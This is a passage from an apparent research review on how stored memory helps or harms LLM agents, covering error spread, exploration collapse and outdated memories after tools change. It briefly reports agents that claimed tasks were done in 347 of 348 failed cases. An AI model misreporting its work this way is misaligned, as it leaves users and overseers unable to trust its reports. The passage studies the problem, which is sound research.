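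Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept trajectories, lessons or both. Each agent completed ten rounds of 50 training tasks and was tested on separate tasks after every round. The tasks were household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They also tested a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores only trajectories and outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the agent relevant trajectories or has a model write temporary guidance from them, which may be a pattern of actions, a plan or a list of warnings. It chooses the option that worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has seldom tried. Any guidance is discarded after the task.

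The table gives success rates after the last round. The average covers three models on all three sets of tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Average | Llama 4 Scout, science tasks | Gemma 4, science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

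Agents that stored only lessons beat the no-memory baseline in all nine combinations, despite the paper's title, but they usually did worse than agents that stored trajectories. Adding lessons to trajectories severely hurt Llama 4 Scout's performance on the science tasks but gave Gemma 4 its best result there. Gemma 4's lead over Anti-Persistence in that case is small compared with the variation between runs.

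A more direct test gave agents the same temporary guidance but varied whether they stored it. On household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it kept it. In online shopping, discarding the guidance improved results by 12.3 points for Llama 4 Scout and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

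Some of Anti-Persistence's overall lead may come from tuning. One setting controls how quickly old results lose weight in the choice between kinds of guidance. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 54.0% of shopping tasks with the value Wang and colleagues chose, but on between 44.7% and 48.7% with the three other values they tried. It succeeded on 50.7% with plain trajectories.

These comparisons show that storing lessons can hurt performance, but not that errors in memory cause new errors. Old lessons might instead take up space that more useful trajectories could have filled. Wang and colleagues therefore traced which lessons had been in view during the runs that produced each new lesson. They flagged a lesson as suspect if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, lessons with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, and the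 largest difference was 55 percentage points. This association doesn't establish cause, because hard tasks could make a lesson and its descendants look bad even if they are all sound. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many lessons were in each group. Xiong and colleagues' experiment, in which performance improved as soon as correct answers replaced an agent's stored ones, is better evidence that errors in memory cause new errors.

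### Early accidents

Ye and colleagues found an example of a questionable method spreading through an agent's memory. In WebArena's map tasks, the site sometimes failed to load a route, so the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. Some of these estimates counted as correct, and ReasoningBank stored the formula as a strategy. The earlier the formula entered memory in a given run, the more often the agent retrieved it on later tasks.

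Lucky successes had almost no effect in Nakayashiki's experiment, where each session had a full log of both tools' results. The map agent had no such record of how often the formula failed. This may explain why a lucky success misled only the map agent, although Ye and colleagues observed the formula spreading but did not test why it spread.

Such accidents make the results of memory designs hard to predict. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found that adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On the software-development site, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

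The order of tasks had an even larger effect. WebArena usually starts with easy tasks, on which an agent without a memory succeeds about 75% of the time, and moves on to much harder ones. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in this order but scored 4.5 points below the no-memory baseline when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks. Early successes may give a model sounder material for its first lessons. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect from only five learning episodes. Of two methods for improving stored procedures, SkillOpt ranked first in the original order and SkillBoost ranked first in the reverse order.

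In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem using a single fact, a figure about an invented company. They began with a store of ten records, nine of which gave a false figure. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a store more than half false, 39 with one at least two-thirds true, and only eight in between.

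Two runs of Gemma 3 show how later answers can depend on the first. In both runs, seven of the first eight records were false. In one, the model gave the true figure at the first step and in 148 of the 150 steps overall. In the other, it gave the false figure at the first step and in 146 steps overall. An average over such runs would be far from the result of almost every run. Levitt and March described a similar dependence on early choices in organizations during good times.

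The model could not know which figure about an invented company was true, so this experiment mostly measures how strongly an early answer persists in a store. Models resisted false records somewhat better when they had relevant knowledge. When shown only false records about real facts, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. The rates should not be applied to working agents, because Chen and colleagues planted the original errors and retrieved records at random. For stores that began 10% false, retrieving by similarity instead lowered the share of runs that ended up mostly false by 50 percentage points.

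The timing of corrections mattered too. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records during some runs. The store ended up mostly false in 47% of runs without these records, 40% of runs in which they came last, and 20% of runs in which they came first.

### What separates improvement from decline

The number of updates matters less than what happens in each one. Hippo still had a large advantage after 400 tasks, while ten rounds of rewriting were enough to degrade the puzzle memory. Varied tasks are useful because lessons from a narrow range of tasks don't transfer, but they do harm when a model merges their lessons into one rule. Keeping the trajectories helps with both problems, since a later reader can still see where a lesson came from and which cases it left out.

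Poor feedback makes errors last longer. Asadolahi and colleagues tested their model of self-grading on an agent that wrote database queries and approved 76% of the wrong ones. The model predicted that 45% of trusted memories would be wrong, close to the 42% they observed. It would have predicted only 28% if it had assumed that bad memories don't lead to new errors. They then lowered the scores of memories with visible warning signs, such as a query that returned nothing, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points to 56.9%, so the inflated scores had caused some of the errors.

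Knowing the true outcome is not enough to prevent decline. The model that consolidated the puzzles had the correct solutions, and Ye and colleagues gave ReasoningBank the true result of every task. Zhang and colleagues tested Agentic Context Engineering with and without access to correct outcomes in the seven combinations of tasks and models shown earlier. Access improved results in four combinations and worsened them in three.

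An outcome shows whether a run succeeded but not why. When Ye and colleagues also gave the model the scoring criteria, a record of failed clicks and a description of what the agent could do on the sites, ReasoningBank's success rate in one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the no-memory baseline.

Hippo has a model judge the reasoning behind each success. When Song and colleagues replaced this judge with plain labels of success and failure, performance fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the site. They found that an answer such as "N/A" could count as correct even though the agent had given up before finishing its search. The agent then stored the run as a success and made the same mistake on later tasks. The map site had the most cases of this kind and the largest drop.

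## Tests of whether memory stops agents from finding better methods

An agent can keep its gains over hundreds of tasks while still using a mediocre method, and its average score may not show this. Researchers have therefore compared agents with and without stored experience on tasks where a better method exists.

### The maze and the text games

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term exploration collapse for cases where an agent settles on a familiar rewarding routine and stops finding better ones. In its first example, an agent had 20 attempts of ten steps each in a maze of 25 rooms, and saw only a description of its current room and the exits. A Reflexion agent, which reads its reflections on earlier attempts, settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the room worth 80. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a lower average reward without a memory but sometimes reached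 that room.

Both agents then had 50 attempts at each of three text adventure games. In most cases, Reflexion had a higher average score but a lower maximum. The lower maximum is weak evidence by itself, because a memory that makes an agent more consistent can lower its best score without stopping it from finding better methods. The maze provides better evidence, since a record of visited rooms shows that the Reflexion agent kept to one corridor.

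Li and colleagues next ran tests on nine games, including those three. The table gives average scores over the last five of 50 attempts, with scores for their own design, APEX, in the last column.

| Game | No memory | Reflexion | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Zork3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 10.0 | 46.0 |
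| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 35.0 | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 29.6 | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 144.0 | 322.0 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 5.0 | 29.0 |

Reflexion beat the memoryless agent in all nine games, so its memory helped more than it hurt. APEX's scores show that Reflexion still missed strategies the same model could carry out. Three other memory designs scored below the memoryless agent in only four of 27 comparisons.

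Reflexion did less well on WebArena, where each agent attempted every task five times. Over the last three attempts, Reflexion succeeded 44.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for an agent without memory. It was slightly worse than the memoryless agent on the shopping and map sites and much worse on the forum site (36.2% against 45.7%). An agent that kept transcripts of its attempts reached 50.5%, and APEX reached 55.9%.

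### Keeping track of what the agent has not tried

APEX maintains a map of milestones, such as getting a key or unlocking a treasure room, and records which ones must come first. For each milestone v, it stores the number of attempts, the average reward and the variance. A milestone also gets credit for what it makes possible:

G(v) = r(v) + 0.6 × (sum of G over the attempted milestones that v directly enables).

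If the key earns no points and the treasure room earns 10, the key gets a credit of 6. An agent that looked only at immediate rewards would have no reason to pick up the key.

The agent first pursues any milestone it has never tried. If there are none, it uses Thompson sampling. The software draws a random score for each available milestone from a normal distribution centered on its average reward, with a standard deviation of √(variance/attempts), and the agent pursues the milestone with the highest score. Suppose a familiar milestone has averaged 20 points over 25 attempts and a newer one has averaged 15 over four, both with a variance of 100. The agent would pick the newer one about 18% of the time. If the newer one still averaged 15 after 25 attempts, the agent would pick it only about 4% of the time.

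This rule can choose only among milestones on the map, so every five attempts a model reads summaries of recent play and adds as many as six things to it that the agent noticed but never pursued. In Pentari, one was a chest that the agent had found but not deliberately tried to open. After the model added the chest, the average score rose from 28 to 43. Without this step, APEX scored 5.0 on Ztuu, the same as Reflexion. When APEX kept the step but used occasional random choices instead of Thompson sampling, it scored 1.0.

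APEX is a memory system, so stored experience does not have to narrow an agent's search. It records what happened, as Reflexion's notes do, and also keeps a list of what has not happened yet.

### Early settling without a memory

Language models often settle on one approach even when they have no stored lessons. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview explored too little in 38 of the 47 failed runs it examined, typically by settling early on a mediocre strategy. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) reports that agents in machine-learning contests turned to refining an approach sooner than people did. One agent did most of its strategic thinking in the first quarter of a run.

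*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which models repeatedly chose between two options that gave rewards equally often. At a setting that makes models' answers most predictable, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of unrewarded choices, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. This persistence is the opposite of the hot stove effect. It does not always lead to worse choices, since the same models chose the better option at least 95% of the time when there was one.

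Because of such habits, tests need a baseline agent without memory. *ExpSeek* (2026) includes one and measures the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in three attempts. On several datasets, agents with two earlier designs for reusing experience did worse than the agent without memory. This is consistent with the lower maximums in the text games.

### Erasing an agent's experience partway through

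A more direct test is to stop an agent mid-task, erase its experience but keep its work, and compare what it does next with what it does when nothing is erased. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind APEX, ran this test in *Beyond Final Scores* with seven models on 32 research and engineering tasks. About halfway through each run, they cleared the agent's conversation and notes and removed comments from its code. They then scored the next version of the solution from 0 to 1.

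Keeping the experience usually helped. The average gain ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, except for Kimi K2.7 Code, which had a slight average loss of 0.013. For every model, including Kimi, experience helped on more tasks than it hurt. For example, GPT-5.5 had learned that one way of sorting numbers scored poorly, but it went straight back to that method after its experience was erased.

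The exceptions are close to what the formal models predict. On a cryptographic computation, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and gave it up. With that result in its history, the agent stayed with a weaker approach. After its history was erased, it tried the stronger algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the run that had kept its history. In a similar case in *CaliMem* (2026), an agent's memory correctly recorded that performance fell after a rebalancing step, but the agent concluded that rebalancing generally didn't work and never tried it again.

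Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found larger benefits from erasing memory. They let agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash work on a programming-contest problem until progress had almost stopped. Some agents then continued, while others started over with only the best program so far. Each agent made 30 more proposals.

| Setup | Gain if agents continued | Gain if they started afresh |
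|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that saw each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Starting afresh also cost little more than half as much as continuing. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each setup had only three repetitions and the fresh teams' gains varied widely. The change in behavior was clearer, with a median edit over the first ten proposals of 40 lines for fresh agents and 6 for those that continued.

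On another task, speeding up a program for a simulated processor, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything. In all but one of those turns, they said they could make no further progress. One agent wrote that it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and a team that periodically started over reached 1,077.

The two studies' results probably differ because of when they erased the experience and how long they followed the agents afterward. *Beyond Final Scores* erased it while many agents were still improving and looked only at the next version, so an unfamiliar method had no time to catch up. Tan and colleagues waited until progress had plateaued, then allowed 30 proposals. A memory can therefore improve the next version but limit progress over the next 30. Both teams erased the agent's full working history, so their results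 may not apply to a short list of lessons.

### Guidance during training

In *AgentEvolver*, Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) varied how much an agent relied on past experience. Unlike the other systems discussed here, AgentEvolver also updates the model's weights. It trains Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior in its better attempts. They gave the model lessons from earlier runs in only a chosen share of these attempts.

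Before training, guiding a larger share of attempts always raised rewards. During training, it sped up early progress but led to weaker results later, when Zhai and colleagues tested the model without lessons. Guiding half of the attempts worked best, and the larger model trained this way averaged 65.0% on two sets of tool-use tasks, compared with 57.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The later harm has at least two possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Zhai and colleagues attribute it to reduced exploration. This is plausible because the training method scores each attempt against the average of the others, and attempts that all follow the same advice differ less, which leaves less to compare. The other possible cause is that the software removed the lessons from the guided attempts before updating the weights, so the model was learning to reproduce behavior without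 the text that had prompted it. A larger share of guided attempts both reduces variety and makes this mismatch more common.

### Fifty simulated years

*Frontier Autolab* tests for the problem in a simulated company. In each of nine periods from 1990 to 2040, language models playing the firm's departments proposed strategies, a critic criticized them and a board chose one. A judge then scored the decision and added lessons to a "playbook" that the firm had to consult from then on. For the six periods that began between 1990 and 2020, the judge used real history to score the decisions.

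How often the firm changed its business varied with what its playbook contained. In three of the four runs, the playbook contained lessons about markets, buyers or technology, and the firm changed its business at all eight opportunities. In the fourth, the playbook contained only rules for testing ideas, and the firm changed its business three times. That firm ran small manual pilots for fifty years and never built a product, yet it had the highest average score on the historical periods, partly because the scoring rewarded caution.

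These runs do not show that the memory caused the difference. None of them left out the playbook, and the fourth run was also the only one in which the critic kept its own running context. That critic set numerical conditions for abandoning every project. All the firms had instructions to reinvent themselves by default, so frequent change is not a sign of open-minded search.

In all 24 historical periods, the judge scored the firm higher for recognizing the coming technology than for choosing what to build. In the 1996 period of the first run, a memo proposed ranking search results by users' clicks, but the board built an exchange for business documents and dropped the search idea two years later. Like Polaroid's managers, the board preferred what suited the existing business.

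The scores are unreliable because the models had already learned the history in training. Scores rose over time in every run, as they would if the firm were learning from its playbook. But the judge also rated how free each decision was from hindsight, and this rating tended to be lower where the total score was higher (r = −0.58 within runs). The firms may have done better in later periods because the model had learned more about those periods in training. The judge also chose which facts went into each briefing, and in one run its briefing for 1990 highlighted the proposal that led to the World Wide Web. The same model played both the firm and the judge, and the later runs had probably been exposed to records of the first.

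### What a strict test of the competency trap would need

These studies are good evidence that stored experience can narrow an agent's search. But a competency trap also depends on practice, and most of the studies did not measure how practice changed an agent's skill with each method. In the maze, practice hardly mattered, because the agent needed to enter the better room only once to learn what it was worth.

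One case from Tan and colleagues comes closer. A team of agents had reduced the processor program to 1,201 cycles through smaller and smaller improvements. After the team started afresh, one agent tried a very different approach, which needed 1,409 cycles at first and only matched the old program on the second attempt. With a trick borrowed from another agent, the new approach then reached 1,136 cycles. An agent that judged the new approach by its first result would have gone back to the old program. But Tan and colleagues did not continue the team's old sessions for comparison, so it is unknown whether those agents would have found the new approach.

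A researcher could test for the trap with two invented tools, so that the model has no skill with either from training. The researcher would first assign each agent a single tool and record its success and cost at every use. These learning curves must show that the new tool starts out worse than the practiced old one and later overtakes it, as in the earlier worked example. With 100 independent runs, the standard error of each success rate would be at most five percentage points.

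Agents would then practice under different conditions before choosing freely between the tools on a further hundred tasks:

| Early practice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Old tool only | Creates the conditions for a trap |
| Both tools equally | Shows what agents choose when they have practiced both |
| Old tool only, then the researcher removes the instructions from the notes | Tests whether skill with the old tool keeps agents using it |
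| Old tool only, then the researcher removes the record of successes | Tests whether confidence in the old tool keeps agents using it |

If the first group stayed with the old tool, the second switched, and the learning curves showed that the first group would have done better by switching, the first group would be in a competency trap. The no-memory baseline would show only which tool the model uses by default, because an agent that can't store notes never improves with either.

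In a further variation, researchers could tell some agents the exact current success rate of each tool. This would rule out the hot stove effect, because an unlucky first result could no longer mislead them. In another, researchers could tell some agents that only five tasks remain. The new tool would then have too little time to catch up, so the agents' choices would show whether they consider the future.

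The agents should also gain their experience by doing the tasks themselves. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools had changed, and found that histories written by researchers can hide the harm outdated experience does. If such a history included one step in which the agent checked its result, later agents copied the check and avoided most of the errors.

A harder version of the test would use a new tool that shows no benefit at first. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) analyzes a choice between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and another that gives nothing for an unknown number of uses, then steadily growing rewards. If the second option gives nothing five times and then 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, its total reward passes the first option's on the twelfth use. Even APEX would probably fail this test. It prioritizes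 untried milestones, but a milestone that has earned nothing several times has a low average reward and almost no variance, so the agent would stop choosing it just before the rewards began.

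## Tests of stored knowledge after the world has changed

In most of the experiments so far, the tools and facts that agents had learned about stayed the same. In ordinary use they change, so a correct memory can become wrong without anyone editing it.

### How a correct memory becomes outdated

A stored item depends on conditions that are seldom recorded with it. If a calendar service renames a field, for example, saved calls that fill in the old field no longer add participants. A coding agent's setup procedure may still install a software package after its maintainers have abandoned it. A note that a user cycles to work becomes outdated when the user breaks a leg. An agent can also keep using a workaround after the fault it avoided has been fixed. If the route planner on WebArena's map site were repaired, an agent that had stored the haversine formula could go on estimating distances with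 it, and no error would prompt it to stop.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, measured how often tools change on 515 servers that offer them to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. By the servers' latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that few systems check for such changes before a skill fails, although *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a monitor that does.

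An outdated procedure often produces no error message. Xu and colleagues point out that in the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. If a service reversed its scale, it would still accept an agent's saved call but give the task the wrong priority.

Similarity search keeps finding outdated entries because their wording still matches the task, while the correction may match less well. For example, a message about a broken leg can make a stored entry about someone's commute outdated without mentioning commuting.

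Forgetting old entries does not always help either. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose removing an entry when its weight falls below a threshold. The weight is

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, and η and κ control how fast the weight falls. With η at 100 turns and κ at 1, an entry that the agent hasn't retrieved for 100 turns has a weight of 0.37. But an outdated entry that the agent retrieves every ten turns never falls below 0.90. If similarity search keeps finding it, the rule keeps treating it as fresh.

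### Changes that a user never announces

Most tests of outdated memory concern facts. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice when a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios, each hidden in a long history of conversations, and three queries per scenario. In the cycling example, the queries would be:

- **A direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
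- **A false premise:** since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- **An ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Some scenarios change the remembered attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Others change a related attribute that the remembered one depends on, as in the broken leg example. In each table cell, the first figure is for changes to the remembered attribute and the second is for changes to a related one.

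| Model | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% / 21.5% | 1% / 0% | 21.5% / 7.5% | 14.6% |
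| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5% / 9% | 1.5% / 0% | 21.5% / 6.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5% / 5.5% | 1.5% / 5% | 8% / 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 2.6% |

Changes to a related attribute were harder for nearly every model, because the model had to work out the connection itself. Models did not always act on changes they recognized. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered direct questions correctly, but it accepted most false premises.

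Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems running on GPT-4o mini. Only LightMem, which scored 17.8%, did better than the same model reading the conversations directly. For direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time but ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time. These questions name the old habit, which favors the old entry. For ordinary requests, LightMem ranked the old evidence first in 25.5% of cases and the new evidence first in 20.2%. Even when it had retrieved the new evidence for these requests, it failed 78.6% of the time. A prototype that decides which old entries to invalidate whenever it stores a new one scored 68.0%.

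These scores may understate what agents can do now, since the benchmark predates the strongest current models. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user has moved away, and would fail if it assumed the user was traveling.

### When the old fact and its correction are both in view

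*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) separated finding a correction from using it. Models read numbered statements and were told that when two conflicted, the higher-numbered one replaced the other. For each of 74 questions, a model saw four statements. In one version, these were the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

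Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B when the input included the obsolete fact. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete answer. The amount of text stayed about the same, so its length cannot explain the drop.

Familiarity might explain part of the effect, because the "updated" facts were invented, while the obsolete ones often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, the test treated Thomas Kyd as the correct author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote it, as the obsolete answer. Both models are also small, so the effect may not be the same size in stronger ones.

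Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance act on updated facts. In the hardest tasks, a user gave the agent a fact, such as an agreed refund, and changed it in a later session. The agent then had to use the latest value in a tool call. Agents without memory almost never succeeded. The table shows success rates for three of the memory designs in support, IT and personal assistance, in that order.

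| Memory design | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves past records by similarity | 90%, 95%, 30% | 70%, 45%, 60% | 70%, 38%, 37% |
| Rewrites a summary after each session | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 100% | 98%, 80%, 100% |
| Overwrites facts in a structured store | 100%, 100%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 90% | 93%, 90%, 90% |

Retrieval also gave inconsistent results on the support tasks, where GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three runs. In a later check with Claude Sonnet 5, the designs ranked in the same order, with retrieval succeeding 75% of the time and each of the other two designs 100%. Supplying every past transcript worked well too, but cost more than other designs with similar results.

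Rewriting summaries worked much better here than rewriting lessons did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A refund has a single latest value, so updating a summary only means replacing the old value, whereas rewriting a lesson also means preserving the conditions under which it applies. These summaries also covered only about five sessions.

In GPT-4.1 mini's first run on the updated tasks, retrieval supplied the correct value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a human check of 100 cases found seven in which the software failed to detect that the agent had used the value. When old and new values appeared together, agents sometimes chose the old one, averaged the two or asked the user. Ignoring a memory can also be prudent. Claude Opus 4.8 recalled some of the updated refunds correctly but declined to pay them without a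 supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was the user's statement.

Mishra and Mishra then added outdated records to the memories of agents doing support tasks. The success rate of a hybrid of retrieval and the structured store fell by 25 points, the only statistically significant drop. The hybrid had already done worse than the structured store alone on updated facts, because retrieval brought back values that the store had overwritten. The structured store alone lost 20 points, but the drop was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The experiment had only ten sequences of tasks per condition, too few to show that the other designs are safe.

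The 30 of 55 cases and the uneven harm suggest that agents do not consistently follow the facts they store. They will therefore ignore some outdated records, but they may also keep using an old value after a correction is added, especially if the old value remains in view. Replacing the old entry should work better than storing the correction beside it. This applies to facts with one current value. Agents may follow a familiar sequence of actions more closely than they follow stored facts.

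### Constraints that agents do not check

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories about a business, each linked to its source record. One memory was a stored constraint, which is a fact that rules out an action. According to this memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the business must not use it again. In half of the scenarios, a newer record had lifted this ban. An agent that checked the memory would see the newer record, but it could check only two of the six memories.

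Agents checked the prohibition in 20.1% of cases, below the 33% expected by chance. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, they checked the memory 66.9% of the time. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount attractive. Agents still obeyed a withdrawn prohibition in 116 of 150 cases. All 32 agents that checked the memory followed the newer record, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not.

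This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the correcting evidence already existed and the agent only needed to look at it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on the prohibition, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten other models, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

A working agent doesn't know which memory to check. A general instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action was almost as useful as that knowledge, raising the number from 16 to 150 out of 150 in a related scenario. In that scenario, though, the outdated constraint applied to the tempting action, so the instruction favored the memory that needed checking. Showing the date of each memory's latest source record made no clear difference. The problem also shrank when agents had more checks. They checked the prohibition in 17.0% of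 cases with two checks and 88.7% with four.

A follow-up study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), added a note about which memory to check first. Claude Opus 5 checked the right memory in all 40 cases when the note described it as a record that could invalidate a direction the agent was not planning to take. It did so in none of 40 cases when the note gave only the memory's number, and in 2 of 40 when the note gave both the description and the number. On a panel of nine other models, the description outperformed the number by only seven points, so developers cannot assume that wording that works for one model will work for another.

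Neither study shows how often constraints become outdated. If most prohibitions remain valid, an agent with few checks may reasonably spend them elsewhere.

### Stored procedures after a tool changes

Fewer experiments test stored procedures, and they need a careful baseline because a changed tool may be harder to use even for an agent with no outdated procedures. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no stored procedures from the old versions, completed about 14% less of their tasks on updated servers. Adding modules for memory, planning and reflection helped them adapt.

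*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested agents on newer versions of GitLab, a software-development site, using memories built on either an old version or the newer ones. Earlier memory designs scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower with the old memories than with the new ones. This comparison does not establish that an old memory is worse than none.

Xu and colleagues compared agents that had outdated experience with agents that had none. Their agents completed a task with a calendar, a to-do list or a mail client, then did a similar task after a detail of the service had changed without notice. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time and those with outdated experience 23%. Following the old meaning was reasonable in this case, because the earlier user had explained it and the agents had no sign that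 it had changed.

The errors were clearer when the current tool definition listed the new field, value or structure. In these cases, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time, while almost all agents without experience succeeded. Experienced agents rarely searched the documentation, whether or not their experience was still valid. They reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failures where the documentation was complete.

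More practice made the problem worse. With complete documentation, success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Performance dropped less for agents that kept written notes or reusable scripts than for agents that still had the earlier task in the conversation. *MemTransfer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in navigation, where memories of whole trajectories worked best under familiar conditions but declined more than abstract memories when conditions differed.

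Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back the result after each change raised success to 91%, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The agents still made the old call first, so this instruction helped them repair the error but did not prevent it.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a case where the way a procedure was stored affected whether an agent repeated a mistake. In one puzzle game, a control reversed direction between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 used the old direction in the next level and failed at first. Two then rewrote their scripts to take the direction as an input, and at the next reversal they found the right one within a few actions. The third only replaced the old value with the new one and made the same mistake again.

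An outdated procedure does not always cause an error. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a shopping procedure that adds up the prices of the cheapest item in each category, then introduced a discount that made a different pair of items cheaper. The model found the cheaper pair every time, but its input included all the prices and rules, and Cao ran each version only once.

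Memory can also remain useful overall when only part of it becomes outdated. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated workplaces with 26 unannounced changes. The models averaged 18 without stored experience and 60 with it. The average with stored experience fell to 36 on the first task after a change, but agents could still use whatever had not changed. Limited budgets for exploration also favored agents that remembered. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the agent needed the detail that had changed.

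Huang and colleagues also examined the agents' records. When an agent's records had been correct before a change, they contained 21% of the required updates after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The agents kept about 90% of what was still valid, so their main difficulty was replacing outdated entries.

The results also suggest that procedures may take longer to correct than facts. The benefit of memory initially fell by 36 to 37 points both when the locations of things changed and when the tools that could complete an operation changed. By the fourth affected task, the benefit had almost fully recovered after location changes but was still nine points lower after tool changes. However, the two kinds of change occurred in different workplaces, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

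## Observations of agents that run for a long time

Experiments mostly find the kinds of failure they were designed to detect. Some researchers and companies have instead let agents run for hours or months and then reviewed what the agents did and wrote. In most of these projects, nobody ran a copy of the agent without its memory for comparison. In a study of agents on a simulated island, however, the researchers made this comparison and also knew which of the agents' beliefs were false.

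### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of the island and gave them no task. Each ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which was the Spire. The agents could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

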